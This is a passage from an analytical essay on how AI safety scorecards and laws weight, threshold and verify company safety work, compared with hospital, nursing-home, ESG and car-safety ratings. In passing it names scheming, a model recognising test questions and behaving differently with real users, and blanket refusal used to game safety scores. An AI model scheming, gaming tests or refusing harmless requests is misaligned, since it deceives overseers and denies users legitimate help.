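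CMS conceded that a hospital could lose a star even though its overall performance had improved. It defended penalizing the lowest quarter of hospitals as a way to press all hospitals to become safer, not only a few extremely poor ones. It also said that hospitals still had room to improve on every safety measure. This addresses the worry that the rule would punish trivial differences among excellent hospitals, but not the complaint about unpredictability. With a fixed standard, a hospital would know what it had to achieve, and every hospital could pass.

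### The same limit on AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades show how the two hospital rules would work with a fixed standard. Suppose a company needed at least a C- in existential safety to get an overall grade above C. The best grade in that domain was a D+, so no company would meet the requirement. But only Anthropic had an overall grade above C, so its C+ would become a C and the other eight companies' grades would stay the same.

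The limit would also change what OpenAI had to do to earn a C+. A small improvement almost anywhere would otherwise be enough, but under the limit OpenAI would need a much better plan for controlling highly capable AI. This is the intended effect of a minimum requirement. But if OpenAI considered a C- in existential safety out of reach, it might neither improve its plan nor make the small improvements elsewhere.

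If every company below the standard lost one grade instead, Anthropic would get a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would fail. The companies would mostly stay in the same order, and these six would all have a reason to improve. The three that had already failed could not drop any further, like the one-star hospitals.

### How two laws judge a company

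AI safety laws work more like minimum requirements than a scorecard. The EU and California differ in who writes the standard.

In Europe, the criteria for a framework come from outside the company. A provider that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice must assign four responsibilities for risk, and a detailed account of three does not make up for omitting the fourth. The Code avoids part of the problem that Stein-Perlman's readers raised, because a company that prefers another method can decline to sign. It must then persuade the AI Office that its method is adequate, without a ready-made checklist to point to.

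California relies much more on the company's own statements. Its penalty clause, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025), allows a large developer to be fined for four kinds of failure. A developer can comply with each requirement in a way that improves safety or public knowledge, but there is often an easier way that does neither.

| Failure | Useful way to avoid it | Cheaper way to avoid it |
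|---|---|---|
| Not publishing or submitting a required document | Publish an informative one | Cover each required topic briefly |
| Making a prohibited false or misleading statement | Check the facts before publishing | Publish fewer facts |
| Not reporting a safety incident as required | Investigate and report it | Interpret the definition of an incident narrowly |
| Not following its own framework | Keep its promises | Promise less |

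The law treats whether a violation occurred as a yes-or-no question, but the fine for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. In those categories, a company doesn't have to report a near miss, although near misses can be the least harmful way to learn that a safeguard doesn't work.

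### Specific promises and the risk of a fine

Scorecards reward precise commitments, but California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague ones. SaferAI, for example, gave Anthropic full marks for its precise testing schedule. If a company puts such a schedule in the framework that binds it under the law, anyone who learns the date of a late test can identify a violation. A promise to test "regularly" would earn fewer points, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the company had broken it.

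The risk of a fine is easy to put into the basic model. Let q be the chance that the company breaks a promise, p the chance that the state then proves it, F the fine for each violation, and n the number of violations that a court counts. The expected fine is

q × p × n × F

Suppose a specific promise is worth $100,000 to a company's reputation, and the state proves half of all broken promises and fines the company the full $1 million for each one it proves. A careful company with a 1% chance of breaking the promise expects to pay $5,000, so it makes the promise, while a careless company with a 50% chance expects to pay $250,000, so it doesn't. Without the law, both would have made the promise, and readers couldn't have told them apart. In this case the threat of a fine makes the scorecard more accurate, because only the careful company earns the points.

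The result changes if a court counts one lapse as many violations, perhaps one for each model or each day. With thirty violations, the careful company's expected fine rises to $150,000, and it decides to stay vague, as the careless company already did under the moderate fine. The fine then no longer separates the two companies. The law is unclear about what counts as a violation, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to plan for the higher figure.

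These amounts are small for a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, because one maximum fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Breaking a promise may hurt the company more through bad publicity, private lawsuits, or the delay involved in keeping the promise after all. A company that has promised to stop development could lose far more by stopping than by paying the fine.

Companies also wrote vaguely before they could be fined for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together without any company breaking a promise. xAI weakened its commitment to outside testing in August 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, according to the Future of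 Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and xAI might have been preparing for the law. But companies have ordinary reasons to avoid firm commitments, and nobody has shown that the prospect of fines made the wording worse.

A company could respond by putting only what it is sure to do into the framework that the law makes binding, and publishing its more ambitious plans separately as a voluntary policy. This could let the company look responsible without accepting any risk. It could equally be an honest way to separate firm commitments from research goals, which readers often can't tell apart in a single document. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to the voluntary policy if it described plans the company had already abandoned.

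Scorers would have to decide how to grade a company's binding and voluntary documents. If they treated both alike, a company could earn full points for promises that nobody can enforce. If they graded only the binding document, companies would have less reason to publish the voluntary one, and outsiders would learn less about what companies hope to do. Scorers could instead give some credit for a voluntary promise and more for the same promise in the binding document, which would reward companies for accepting the legal risk.

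### When one gap defeats the whole

Whether a minimum requirement is better than an average depends largely on how the safeguards work together. Suppose a thief can steal a model by breaking into the network, bribing an employee or compromising a supplier, and chooses the easiest route. The company's protection is then only as good as its weakest defence.

| Company | Network | Employees | Suppliers | Average | Chance of stopping the thief |
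|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An average ranks company A higher, even though company A almost never stops a thief who knows where to look. Spending more on its network would raise its score without helping it stop that thief. A minimum of 50% for every route would rank the two companies correctly, because company A would fail and company B would pass.

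Other safeguards work as successive layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a user who wants help with a biological weapon must get past the model's own refusal, a filter on its answers and a team that looks for suspicious accounts. If each stops 80% of attempts and they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get through. A company with no monitoring team could do equally well with the other two layers if each stopped about 91%. Here a compulsory monitoring team would force the company to spend money that it could use just as well elsewhere. (In practice, layers often fail together. A trick that gets past the model may also deceive the filter, which is a reason to want some variety.)

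Patient safety falls in between. A high infection rate doesn't undo a hospital's success in treating heart attacks the way one unlocked door makes the other locks useless. But many people would refuse to call a hospital excellent if it often infected its patients, whatever its other results. The four-star limit reflects that judgement about what "excellent" should mean. The calculation can't show whether the judgement is correct, and patients choosing a surgeon may reasonably disagree with it.

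A minimum also makes sense for an item that scorers need in order to check the others. If a company publishes no framework, nobody can check whether it follows one. If it keeps no record of incidents, a low number of reported incidents doesn't show that few occurred. CMS similarly doesn't rate hospitals with too little data. But hospitals generally can't choose which of their results CMS publishes, while AI companies often can choose which of their own results become public. Applying a safety minimum only to companies with enough published evidence would therefore reward the others for withholding it.

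### Companies that cannot reach the minimum

The main drawback of a minimum requirement is that it may give weak companies no reason to try, as in the earlier example of the company with a budget of 7. How much this matters depends on where the scorer sets the minimum. Suppose there are ten companies, and the first can do at most 1 unit of safety work, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Each does just enough to meet the highest standard it can, and does nothing if it can't meet any.

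| Rule | Companies that do the work | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| One minimum at 3 | 8 companies, 3 units each | 24 |
| One minimum at 5 | 6 companies, 5 units each | 30 |
| One minimum at 8 | 3 companies, 8 units each | 24 |
| Separate minimums at 3, 6 and 9 for successive grades | 8 companies, 3 to 9 units each | 45 |

If the companies did everything they could, the total would be 55. A single minimum achieves at most 30, because a low one requires too little of the strong companies and the weak ones can't meet a high one. A series of rising minimums gets much closer to 55, since most companies can meet at least one. For example, a scorecard might require a published framework for a D, testing by outsiders for a C, and proven protection against theft for a B.

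Rising minimums are less useful if only a complete safeguard works. Suppose protection against theft requires 6 units of work, and anything less is worthless. Five companies end up protected whether there is one minimum at 6 or three at 3, 6 and 9. With three minimums, the companies that do 3 units get a passing grade for work that protects nobody. The lower grades should then reward something else useful on its own, such as reporting incidents.

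A scorer can also give companies time to meet a requirement. CMS called for a smaller change in 2026 and a larger one from 2027, which gives hospitals warning before the penalty applies to more of them. Advance notice helps an organisation that could meet the standard with another year of work, but not one that could never afford to meet it.

Weak companies are less free to give up on a minimum when it is set by law. A company that ignores a scorecard's minimum only forgoes a better grade, but one that ignores a legal minimum may have to pay a fine. It will still choose the fine if that costs less than complying. A fine of up to $1 million is probably enough to make a large developer publish a document, which is comparatively cheap to write. It would do far less to make a company keep a promise to delay a product worth hundreds of millions.

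## How weights steer effort

Failing a minimum requirement can ruin a company's result by itself, but how much most other items matter depends on their weight. Any scorecard that produces a total has weights, even if its publisher never chose them. Adding up ten items gives each a tenth of the score, and a reviewer who grades on an overall impression still counts some facts more than others.

In the basic model, doubling an item's weight doubles the reward for working on it. Changing the weights can also change how companies rank, but even when the ranking stays almost the same, the change can alter which work is rewarded most.

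### The weights in the AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) decide for themselves how much each item within a domain matters, but the six domains count equally. Each item therefore counts for less, on average, in domains with more items.

| Domain | Items | Average weight of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
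| Governance and accountability | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Current harms | 9 | 1/54 (1.9%) |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1/60 (1.7%) |

Adding an item to a domain reduces the weight of the others. In 2026 FLI added two items to the current harms domain, one about major safety incidents and one about military use. The average weight of an item in that domain fell from 1/42 of the total to 1/54, so protecting users' privacy added less to a company's score, although nobody had decided that privacy matters less.

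One of the ten information sharing items is whether the company completed FLI's own survey. If reviewers weighted the ten items equally, going from an F to an A on this item would add 4/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. xAI had answered the previous surveys but skipped the latest, and finished 0.05 points short of a D-. Completing the survey might have been enough to raise its grade from an F to a D-, as long as the company's answers didn't lower its marks elsewhere.

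A company can't look up how much weight reviewers give each item. This makes it harder to collect easy points, but also harder to see which improvements the reviewers want. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own emphasis and treating all companies consistently. The weights also depend partly on who sits on the panel, because not every reviewer grades every domain.

### Two other rankings

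Suppose FLI gave one domain half the total weight and each of the other five a tenth. A company's new score would be 0.6 times its published score plus 0.4 times its grade in the favoured domain. The table shows the new scores with risk assessment as the favoured domain, then with current harms.

| Company | Published score | Risk assessment counts for half | Current harms count for half |
|---|---|---|---|
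| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If risk assessment gets more weight, xAI rises from seventh place to fifth. If current harms get more weight instead, xAI drops to eighth, behind DeepSeek, and Meta falls from fourth to sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers had marked xAI down for reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images, including of minors, and Meta partly for its record on children's safety.

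These figures are approximate because FLI publishes domain results only as letters, which appear to be rounded down like the overall grades. A D- could mean anything from 0.7 to just under 1.0, and an F anything below 0.7. Even with this uncertainty, Meta still falls below Alibaba Cloud, but the gap may be narrow, since Meta's score could be as high as 1.19 and Alibaba Cloud's is at least 1.20. The changes in xAI's position might disappear with unrounded scores.

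The top three stay in order under both weightings. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. If one company equals or beats another on everything, no set of weights can reverse them. (FLI does put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment before rounding, so a scorecard that counted almost nothing else could put OpenAI first.)

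### Equal weights and weights by importance

SaferAI gives equal weight to its four groups of items: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each group, Stelling and colleagues weight items by how much they think each one matters for managing risk. FLI uses the same groups as the four items in its safety frameworks domain. Risk governance therefore makes up 25% of a company's score at SaferAI and, on average, about 4% at FLI. A company that appoints a risk officer may gain on both scorecards, but much more on SaferAI's.

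AI Lab Watch set all its weights by judgement, considering both how important a category currently was for safety and how much the available evidence revealed about it. These considerations can conflict when a category matters a great deal but leaves little public evidence. Its category weights were 27, 21, 14, 12, 12, 8 and 6%.

The choice of weights barely affected the results. With seven equal weights, Anthropic would have scored 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21%, and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. The order would have been the same, except that xAI would have caught up with Meta at 4%. The leading companies did better in most categories, so almost any weighting would have ranked them highest.

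Equal weights would have barely changed the ranking, but they would have had a much larger effect on how much companies gained from further work. Ten extra points in risk assessment would have added 1.4 to a company's total instead of 2.7, while ten extra points in planning would have added 1.4 instead of 0.6.

Companies don't put effort into a heavily weighted category if the points are too hard to earn. The second-heaviest category, at 21%, concerned scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safeguards. Anthropic scored 3% there, so full marks would have added 20 points to its total, more than in any other category. But the best score by any company was Google DeepMind's 8%. Companies did far better at publishing and supporting safety research, which had a weight of 14%. Anthropic scored 68% in that category. Companies have other reasons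 to do that work, including recruitment, and they already know how.

### Why scorecards disagree

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21%, one percentage point above Google DeepMind. They compared their results with those of AI Lab Watch, which at the time scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

Different weights can't explain why AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind four times as high as Meta while SaferAI put Meta ahead. In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 results, Google DeepMind beat Meta in all seven categories, so it would have led under any weights. SaferAI's ranking depends more on its weights. Meta led in three of the four groups but trailed in risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves. Raising that group's weight from 25% to 35% would put Google DeepMind very slightly ahead. But even if risk treatment decided the whole score, Google DeepMind would lead by only 27%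 to 20%, far short of AI Lab Watch's four-to-one ratio.

The two scorecards use different evidence. SaferAI rates only companies' safety frameworks. Meta's describes threat scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch scored companies on whether they had tested their models for dangerous abilities, giving Google DeepMind 29% and Meta 1%. That category accounts for almost half the gap between the two companies' overall scores. AI Lab Watch also gave credit for published safety research, which SaferAI's rating leaves out.

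*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) measured the causes of such disagreement among ESG ratings by comparing six raters' scores for 924 firms in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. The study sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how each rater combined its category scores into a total. It then divided the disagreement into three parts.

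| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater includes lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
| Weight | Two raters score the same categories but value them differently | 6% |

Berg and colleagues conclude that aligning the raters' weights "will achieve little". The exact share of the disagreement they attribute to each cause depends on how they grouped the indicators. If they had treated only identical indicators as the same, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope, because no two raters used identical indicators. But they got similar results with another set of categories and with data from 2017.

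The dispute over Meta seems to come from differences in both scope and measurement. The scorecards differ in scope on safety research. Their difference on risk assessment is closer to one of measurement, since SaferAI judges it by what a company promises and AI Lab Watch by what it has done. AI scorecards cover too few of the same companies for anyone to repeat the ESG calculation on them.

The 6% figure concerns disagreement between raters, so it doesn't show that weights hardly affect firms. Suppose one rater gives emissions 80% of the score and labour practices 20%, and another does the reverse. If firms that do well on one usually do well on the other, the two ratings will be similar. But a firm that improves its emissions still earns four times as many points from the first rater as from the second.

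A firm rated by several scorecards responds to their combined weights. If two scorecards matter equally to a company, an item that decides 20% of one score and none of the other is worth as much as an item that decides 10% of both. Berg and colleagues worry that conflicting ratings give firms mixed signals and lead them to invest less in improvement. Meta, for example, could raise its SaferAI score by writing down more threat scenarios, but to do much better with AI Lab Watch it would have had to run more tests.

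They also found a "rater effect", or halo effect. A firm that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in the others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. FLI's panel may have a similar tendency, because one person can grade the same company in several domains. If so, the official weights matter less than they appear to, and a company might gain most by improving whatever shapes a reviewer's general opinion of it.

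### When statistics choose the weights

Scorers can try to avoid judgement calls by deriving weights from data. Until 2020, CMS did this for its US hospital star ratings, using a statistical method called a latent variable model to determine how much each measure counted within its group. The agency itself set the weights of the seven groups. Mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience counted for 22% each, and three smaller groups for 4% each, according to the AAMC's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021).

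The model assumes that one hidden factor, such as a hospital's general safety, drives all the measures in a group. If a few of them rise and fall together, they count as good evidence of that factor and get more weight, as Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains. The weight has little to do with how much a measure matters to patients. A deadly complication would get a low weight if the hospitals that prevented it were no better than others at preventing falls.

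Rush University Medical Center in Chicago examined the formula after CMS told the hospital that its rating would drop from five stars to three. It found that one of the eight safety measures accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety result, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. That measure determined 21.6% of the total rating and the other seven together determined about 0.4%, so a hospital that improved on all seven would have gained almost nothing. Equal weights would have given each measure 2.75%.

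The dominant measure also changed. For the first four releases it was PSI-90, which combines several kinds of harm, including falls and infections. Correlations in newer data then moved most of the weight to complications from knee and hip surgery, which affect far fewer patients. A hospital that had worked hard on PSI-90 could lose its advantage because of a pattern in other hospitals' data. Rush, which had an obvious interest in criticising the formula, reported its analysis to CMS in May 2018, according to Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated*.

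CMS abandoned the model in a 2020 overhaul that took effect with the 2021 ratings. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) says CMS did so because the model was hard to interpret and the agency wanted ratings to be more transparent, stable and predictable. An expert panel that the National Quality Forum convened in September 2020 supported using a simple average of the measures in each group instead. CMS also merged the three smallest groups into one, with a weight of 12%, as *Star Ratings Use Standardized Weighting of Measures* (2021) describes.

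Some hospitals also lost stars under the new method. Kristen Geissler, a consultant, said in Relias Media's *Latest CMS Star Ratings Include Welcome Changes* that she was working with hospitals that had gone from five stars to three, and that dropping the statistical model had affected scores more than any other change. So weights can move rankings a lot if they are extreme enough, as when one measure falls from 98% of a group's weight to an eighth. The same article argues that hospitals can direct their efforts better if they know how CMS will assess them.

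Simple averages still produce weights that nobody chose. If a hospital has results for all eight safety measures, each counts for 2.75% of its total score. If it has only three, each counts for 7.3%, so preventing the same infection helps the score of a small hospital with three results more than that of a large one with eight.

A statistical formula would probably work worse for AI companies. Items that measure how much a company publishes are the most likely to rise and fall together. A latent variable model could easily give those items most of the weight, and its safety score would then mostly measure openness.

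### Items that are easy to fake

Even a scorer who knows exactly how well an item reflects safety may do better to give it less weight than its accuracy suggests. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why with a model of one measure and many people who want to score well on it. In a simple version, a company's result x is

x = η + βγ

Here η is the company's real quality, β is the weight the scorer puts on the measure, and γ is the company's ability to inflate its result. A higher β makes inflation more worthwhile, so companies inflate more. If γ were the same for every company, the scorer could subtract the inflation. Because γ varies, a high result can come from good safety work (high η) or skilful presentation (high γ).

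Suppose a measure would be perfectly accurate if nobody inflated it. A naive scorer gives it a weight of 1, so companies inflate it and the results become less reliable. The scorer studies the new results and lowers the weight, companies inflate less, and so on. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, this process settles at 0.7, the weight a scorer would choose from the resulting data. The best weight is lower, at about 0.6.

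A calculation shows where such numbers can come from. Let η have a variance of 1 and γ a variance of 0.875, with no connection between them, and let the scorer correct for the average amount of inflation. The average squared error in judging companies is then

(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

The first term is the error from using too little of the real information, and the second is the noise from uneven inflation. The total error is 0.875 with a weight of 1, 0.30 with a weight of 0.7, and 0.27 with a weight of 0.6. Reducing the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 loses some real information, but it reduces the noise in the measure by more than enough to compensate.

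At a weight of 0.6, the results are so much less inflated that they would justify a weight of about 0.75, which tempts the scorer to raise it afterwards. If companies expect that, they will inflate their results in anticipation and undo the improvement. The scorer can avoid this by publishing the low weight in advance and keeping to it.

The best weight also depends on how much companies care about the result. If a better score becomes twice as valuable to them, perhaps because large customers start to rely on it, they inflate twice as much at any given weight. The best weight in the example then falls from about 0.6 to 0.43. A scorecard that gains influence should therefore give less weight to the items that companies can inflate.

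In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) extends the problem to scores made from several items and shows that an item should get more weight if it is more accurate or if companies are more alike in their ability to distort it. An item can be easy to fake and still be useful if all companies can fake it equally well. If every company can add 10 points by hiring the same consultant, the scorer can deduct 10 from each and recover the true scores. If some can add nothing and others 20, the scorer can't tell whether a company scored well because it is good or because it writes well. The ability to write an impressive safety framework probably varied a great deal when only some companies had large policy teams. It may vary less now that any company can have an AI model draft one. By Ball's reasoning, that would make such items less misleading to a scorer who knows how much to deduct, even though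 they would be easier to fake.

A scorecard's publisher can promise to underweight a doubtful item, but a customer who sees the separate results can reweight them, which restores the incentive to inflate results. In Ball's model, the customer can therefore make better decisions after seeing only a combined score that gives some items less weight than the evidence warrants and others more.

This appears to be an argument against publishing item scores, but the benefit of hiding them can be tiny. In Ball's example, two items are equally accurate, and the ability to distort varies twice as much for the second as for the first. Without distortion, the items should count equally. Solving the equations gives weights of about 54 to 46 if the customer sees both results, and 56 to 44 for the best combined score. Hiding the separate results reduces the average squared error by less than 0.2%. Employees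 and regulators would lose the details they need to see what a company should fix, which seems too much to give up for so little accuracy.

Both models treat inflation as pure waste and measure success by how accurately the scorer judges companies. Someone who publishes a scorecard to make companies safer has a different aim. An item on incident drills might reveal little about how safe a company is and still deserve a substantial weight if it leads companies to hold useful drills. Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach is more relevant to that aim because it focuses on what work a rule encourages. Ball also assumes that the ability to distort is unrelated to quality, which may be wrong for AI companies, because a company with more money can hire both more security engineers and better writers.

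### Items with no weight

Giving an item zero weight can affect more than the score, as American car safety ratings show. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front hits a barrier. It tested only the driver's side. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles, and many soon earned the top rating.

In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. Some had visible reinforcement only on the driver's side. The institute began rating the passenger side too in 2017.

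Testing only the driver's side was a reasonable choice at first, since every moving car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. The test also seems to have made drivers safer without making passengers less safe. But the rating gave carmakers no extra credit for strengthening the passenger side too, and several strengthened only the driver's side. Buyers who saw a top rating could easily assume it covered the whole front of the car.

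The nearest equivalent on AI scorecards is protecting models from theft. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on this because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. But a company can carefully study whether its model helps hackers and still guard the model itself poorly.

AI Lab Watch gave 12% of its score to preparation for extreme security, but had trouble measuring it. A reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* suggested that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but said that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture it. In the July 2025 results, no company scored above 5% in the category. If the scorer can't see some real improvements in security, the weight rewards only the ones that companies can show.

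Scorers could at least publish, next to each result, a list of the important things they don't score, so that readers don't assume a good grade covers everything. They could also pay for occasional checks of unscored areas, as the car testers did. If companies don't know which area will be checked next, they have some reason to look after all of them.

### Scoring two things together

Companies can get full marks on some measures in an easy but harmful way. For example, an AI model can refuse every dangerous request by refusing every request. A scorer can prevent this by adding a second measure on which companies score worse if they take the easy way.

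Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used this approach for the safety index it launched on December 1, 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. Both kinds of request concern the same type of harm. The index uses five sets of tests, one of which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It gives refusals more weight because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

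How well weights steer effort depends on the formula that combines the scores. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for 70% and answering harmless ones counts for 30%. Under an ordinary weighted average, a model that refuses everything gets 70%, while a more useful model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones gets only 66%. Under a weighted geometric mean, which raises the two shares to the powers 0.7 and 0.3 and then multiplies them, the model that refuses everything gets zero and the other gets about 65%.

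The weights also determine how much helpfulness a developer can give up for more safety and still raise its score. With the ordinary average, adding a filter that catches one more percentage point of harmful requests raises the score as long as the filter blocks fewer than 2.3 more points of harmless ones. With the geometric mean, that limit falls as the model becomes less helpful. It is only about 1.2 points for a model that already refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only half the harmless ones.

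FLI's index uses Stanford's HELM Safety results, which include a test called XSTest, as one of its nine items on current harms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts that pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are unsafe, so a model loses points for being too cautious as well as for being too compliant. The lab also lists the test as saturated, meaning that leading models have little left to gain on it. Once companies have earned nearly all the points for an item, its weight gives them little reason to do more.

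The new index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is often a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add them later. Some of the industry partners that helped choose which harms to cover, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves. The index tests open-weight models without separate safety filters because a determined attacker could run them that way. Mistral complained that FLI's index ignores the safeguards Mistral's customers add, and it would probably object to this too. As with the ESG ratings, such choices about what to test and how may affect the results more than the balance between refusals and answers.

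Pairing measures could help with other items on AI scorecards. For example, a scorer could combine the number of safety incidents a company reports with an outside check of how well it detects them. Hiding incidents would then improve the first measure but worsen the second. Pairing fails if one trick improves both measures, such as when a model recognises the test questions and behaves differently with real users.

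## Scoring documents and self-reports

Companies supply most of the evidence that AI scorecards use. They write the safety frameworks, publish the test results and answer the surveys, so they earn many of their points for what they say about their safety work. Their actual practices may be weaker than these descriptions suggest, or strong but never written down.

### Promises on paper

Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework contains a commitment, and they acknowledge that they can't judge whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company can earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by people who lack the expertise to do it. To detect such problems, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

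SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. The researchers give three reasons for later narrowing the ratings to frameworks. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper or a model card (a document that describes a model's abilities and test results) may record something the company did only once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but outsiders can't tell whether it continued if the company's framework doesn't mention it. Large companies also publish much more than small ones, and model cards vary in detail even within one company. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out most of the evidence about whether companies do what they promised.

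xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card. SaferAI rated only the text, so this omission couldn't lower xAI's score. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final version, published in August, no longer included them.

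The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports that can contradict a company's account. For instance, it considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Journalists can discover a dispute like that more easily than a safety test a company quietly skipped. The Institute still has only companies' own accounts of most internal work, although the 2026 edition of its scorecard calls their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

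### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The government created no system for monitoring whether they followed through. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tries to determine whether they did, using evidence made public by the end of 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the original text.

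Companies were scored only on what they had published themselves, not on leaks or press reports. This was partly for fairness, since it meant that "companies themselves control their scores". Under this rule, a zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score zero on them.

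OpenAI met 25 of the 30 items and scored 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last at 13%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen at zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average couldn't exceed 21%.) Anthropic was the only company with public evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

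Companies are sensible to keep some details of their security private, because a full description would help thieves. But every security item was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The 17% could mean that the industry protects its models badly, or that it protects them well and says little about it. Reading more public documents would not settle which.

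Companies also got points for items that didn't apply to them. Four items concerned labels or hidden marks in AI-generated images and audio, and companies that don't make models that generate these got all four points automatically. Those points were worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

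They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

### Nursing homes and their own figures

American nursing homes offer a longer record of what happens when organisations supply the data for their own ratings. In 2008 CMS, the agency behind the hospital star ratings, began giving each home one to five stars. State inspections set the base rating. The homes reported their staffing and the data behind quality measures such as falls and bedsores, and good results on these could raise the rating by up to two stars. A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore reach five through data it had reported itself.

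Nursing home ratings rose quickly. Katie Thomas reported in *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (*New York Times*, 2014) that 37% of homes had four or five stars overall in 2009 and nearly half did in 2013. By early 2015, about 80% had four or five stars for the quality measures. CMS then raised its standards, which lowered the quality rating of about two-thirds of homes.

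The inspection stars couldn't have risen in the same way, because CMS fixed the share of homes in each state that got each number of stars. The underlying results were mixed. *Nursing Home Quality* (US Government Accountability Office, 2015) found that serious problems recorded by inspectors fell by 41% per home between 2005 and 2014, while complaints rose by 21%. So the gap between the two kinds of stars is weak evidence that homes inflated their figures. Comparing a home's report with an independent record of the same event is a much better test.

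Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry (2020) made that comparison in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*. They used hospital bills to identify 150,828 falls between 2011 and 2015 that had seriously injured nursing home residents, then checked whether the homes had reported them to CMS. The homes had reported only 57.5%. They reported 59% of falls by white residents but only 46% of falls by nonwhite residents, so a home's published fall rate also depended on its residents' race.

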